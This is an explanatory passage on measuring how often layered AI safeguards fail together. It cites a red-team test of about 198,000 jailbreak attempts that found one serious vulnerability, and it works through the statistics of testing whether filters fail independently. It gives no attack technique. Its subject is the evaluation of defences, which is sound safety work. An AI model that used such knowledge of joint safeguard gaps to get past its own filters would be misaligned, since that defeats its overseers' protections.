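A developer could measure the combined effect of its safeguards by running the same harmful requests through all of them and recording which requests each layer missed. Published joint miss rates for any developer's complete set of safeguards are hard to find. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it more strongly: "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

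In a production test reported by Cunningham and colleagues, human testers spent about 1,700 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts to get past the protected model and its filters, and found one serious vulnerability. This is a rate of 0.005 per 1,000 attempts, compared with 0.019 for an earlier system. But with only one success, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.0001 and 0.028, so the comparison does not firmly establish an improvement. The test also measured the system as a whole, so it does not show how often the model, probe and classifier failed together.

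Testing safeguards separately cannot show how often they fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured seven safeguards, found that they did not fail independently, and concluded that developers need to test the assembled system.

Confirming that two filters are independent would take a large test. If each misses 1% of harmful requests, a developer would need about 30,000 harmful requests without a joint miss to be 95% confident that the two filters together miss no more than one in 10,000. Detecting a serious overlap would take a much smaller test. At a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 harmful requests would produce about five joint misses, compared with an expected 0.1 for independent filters.
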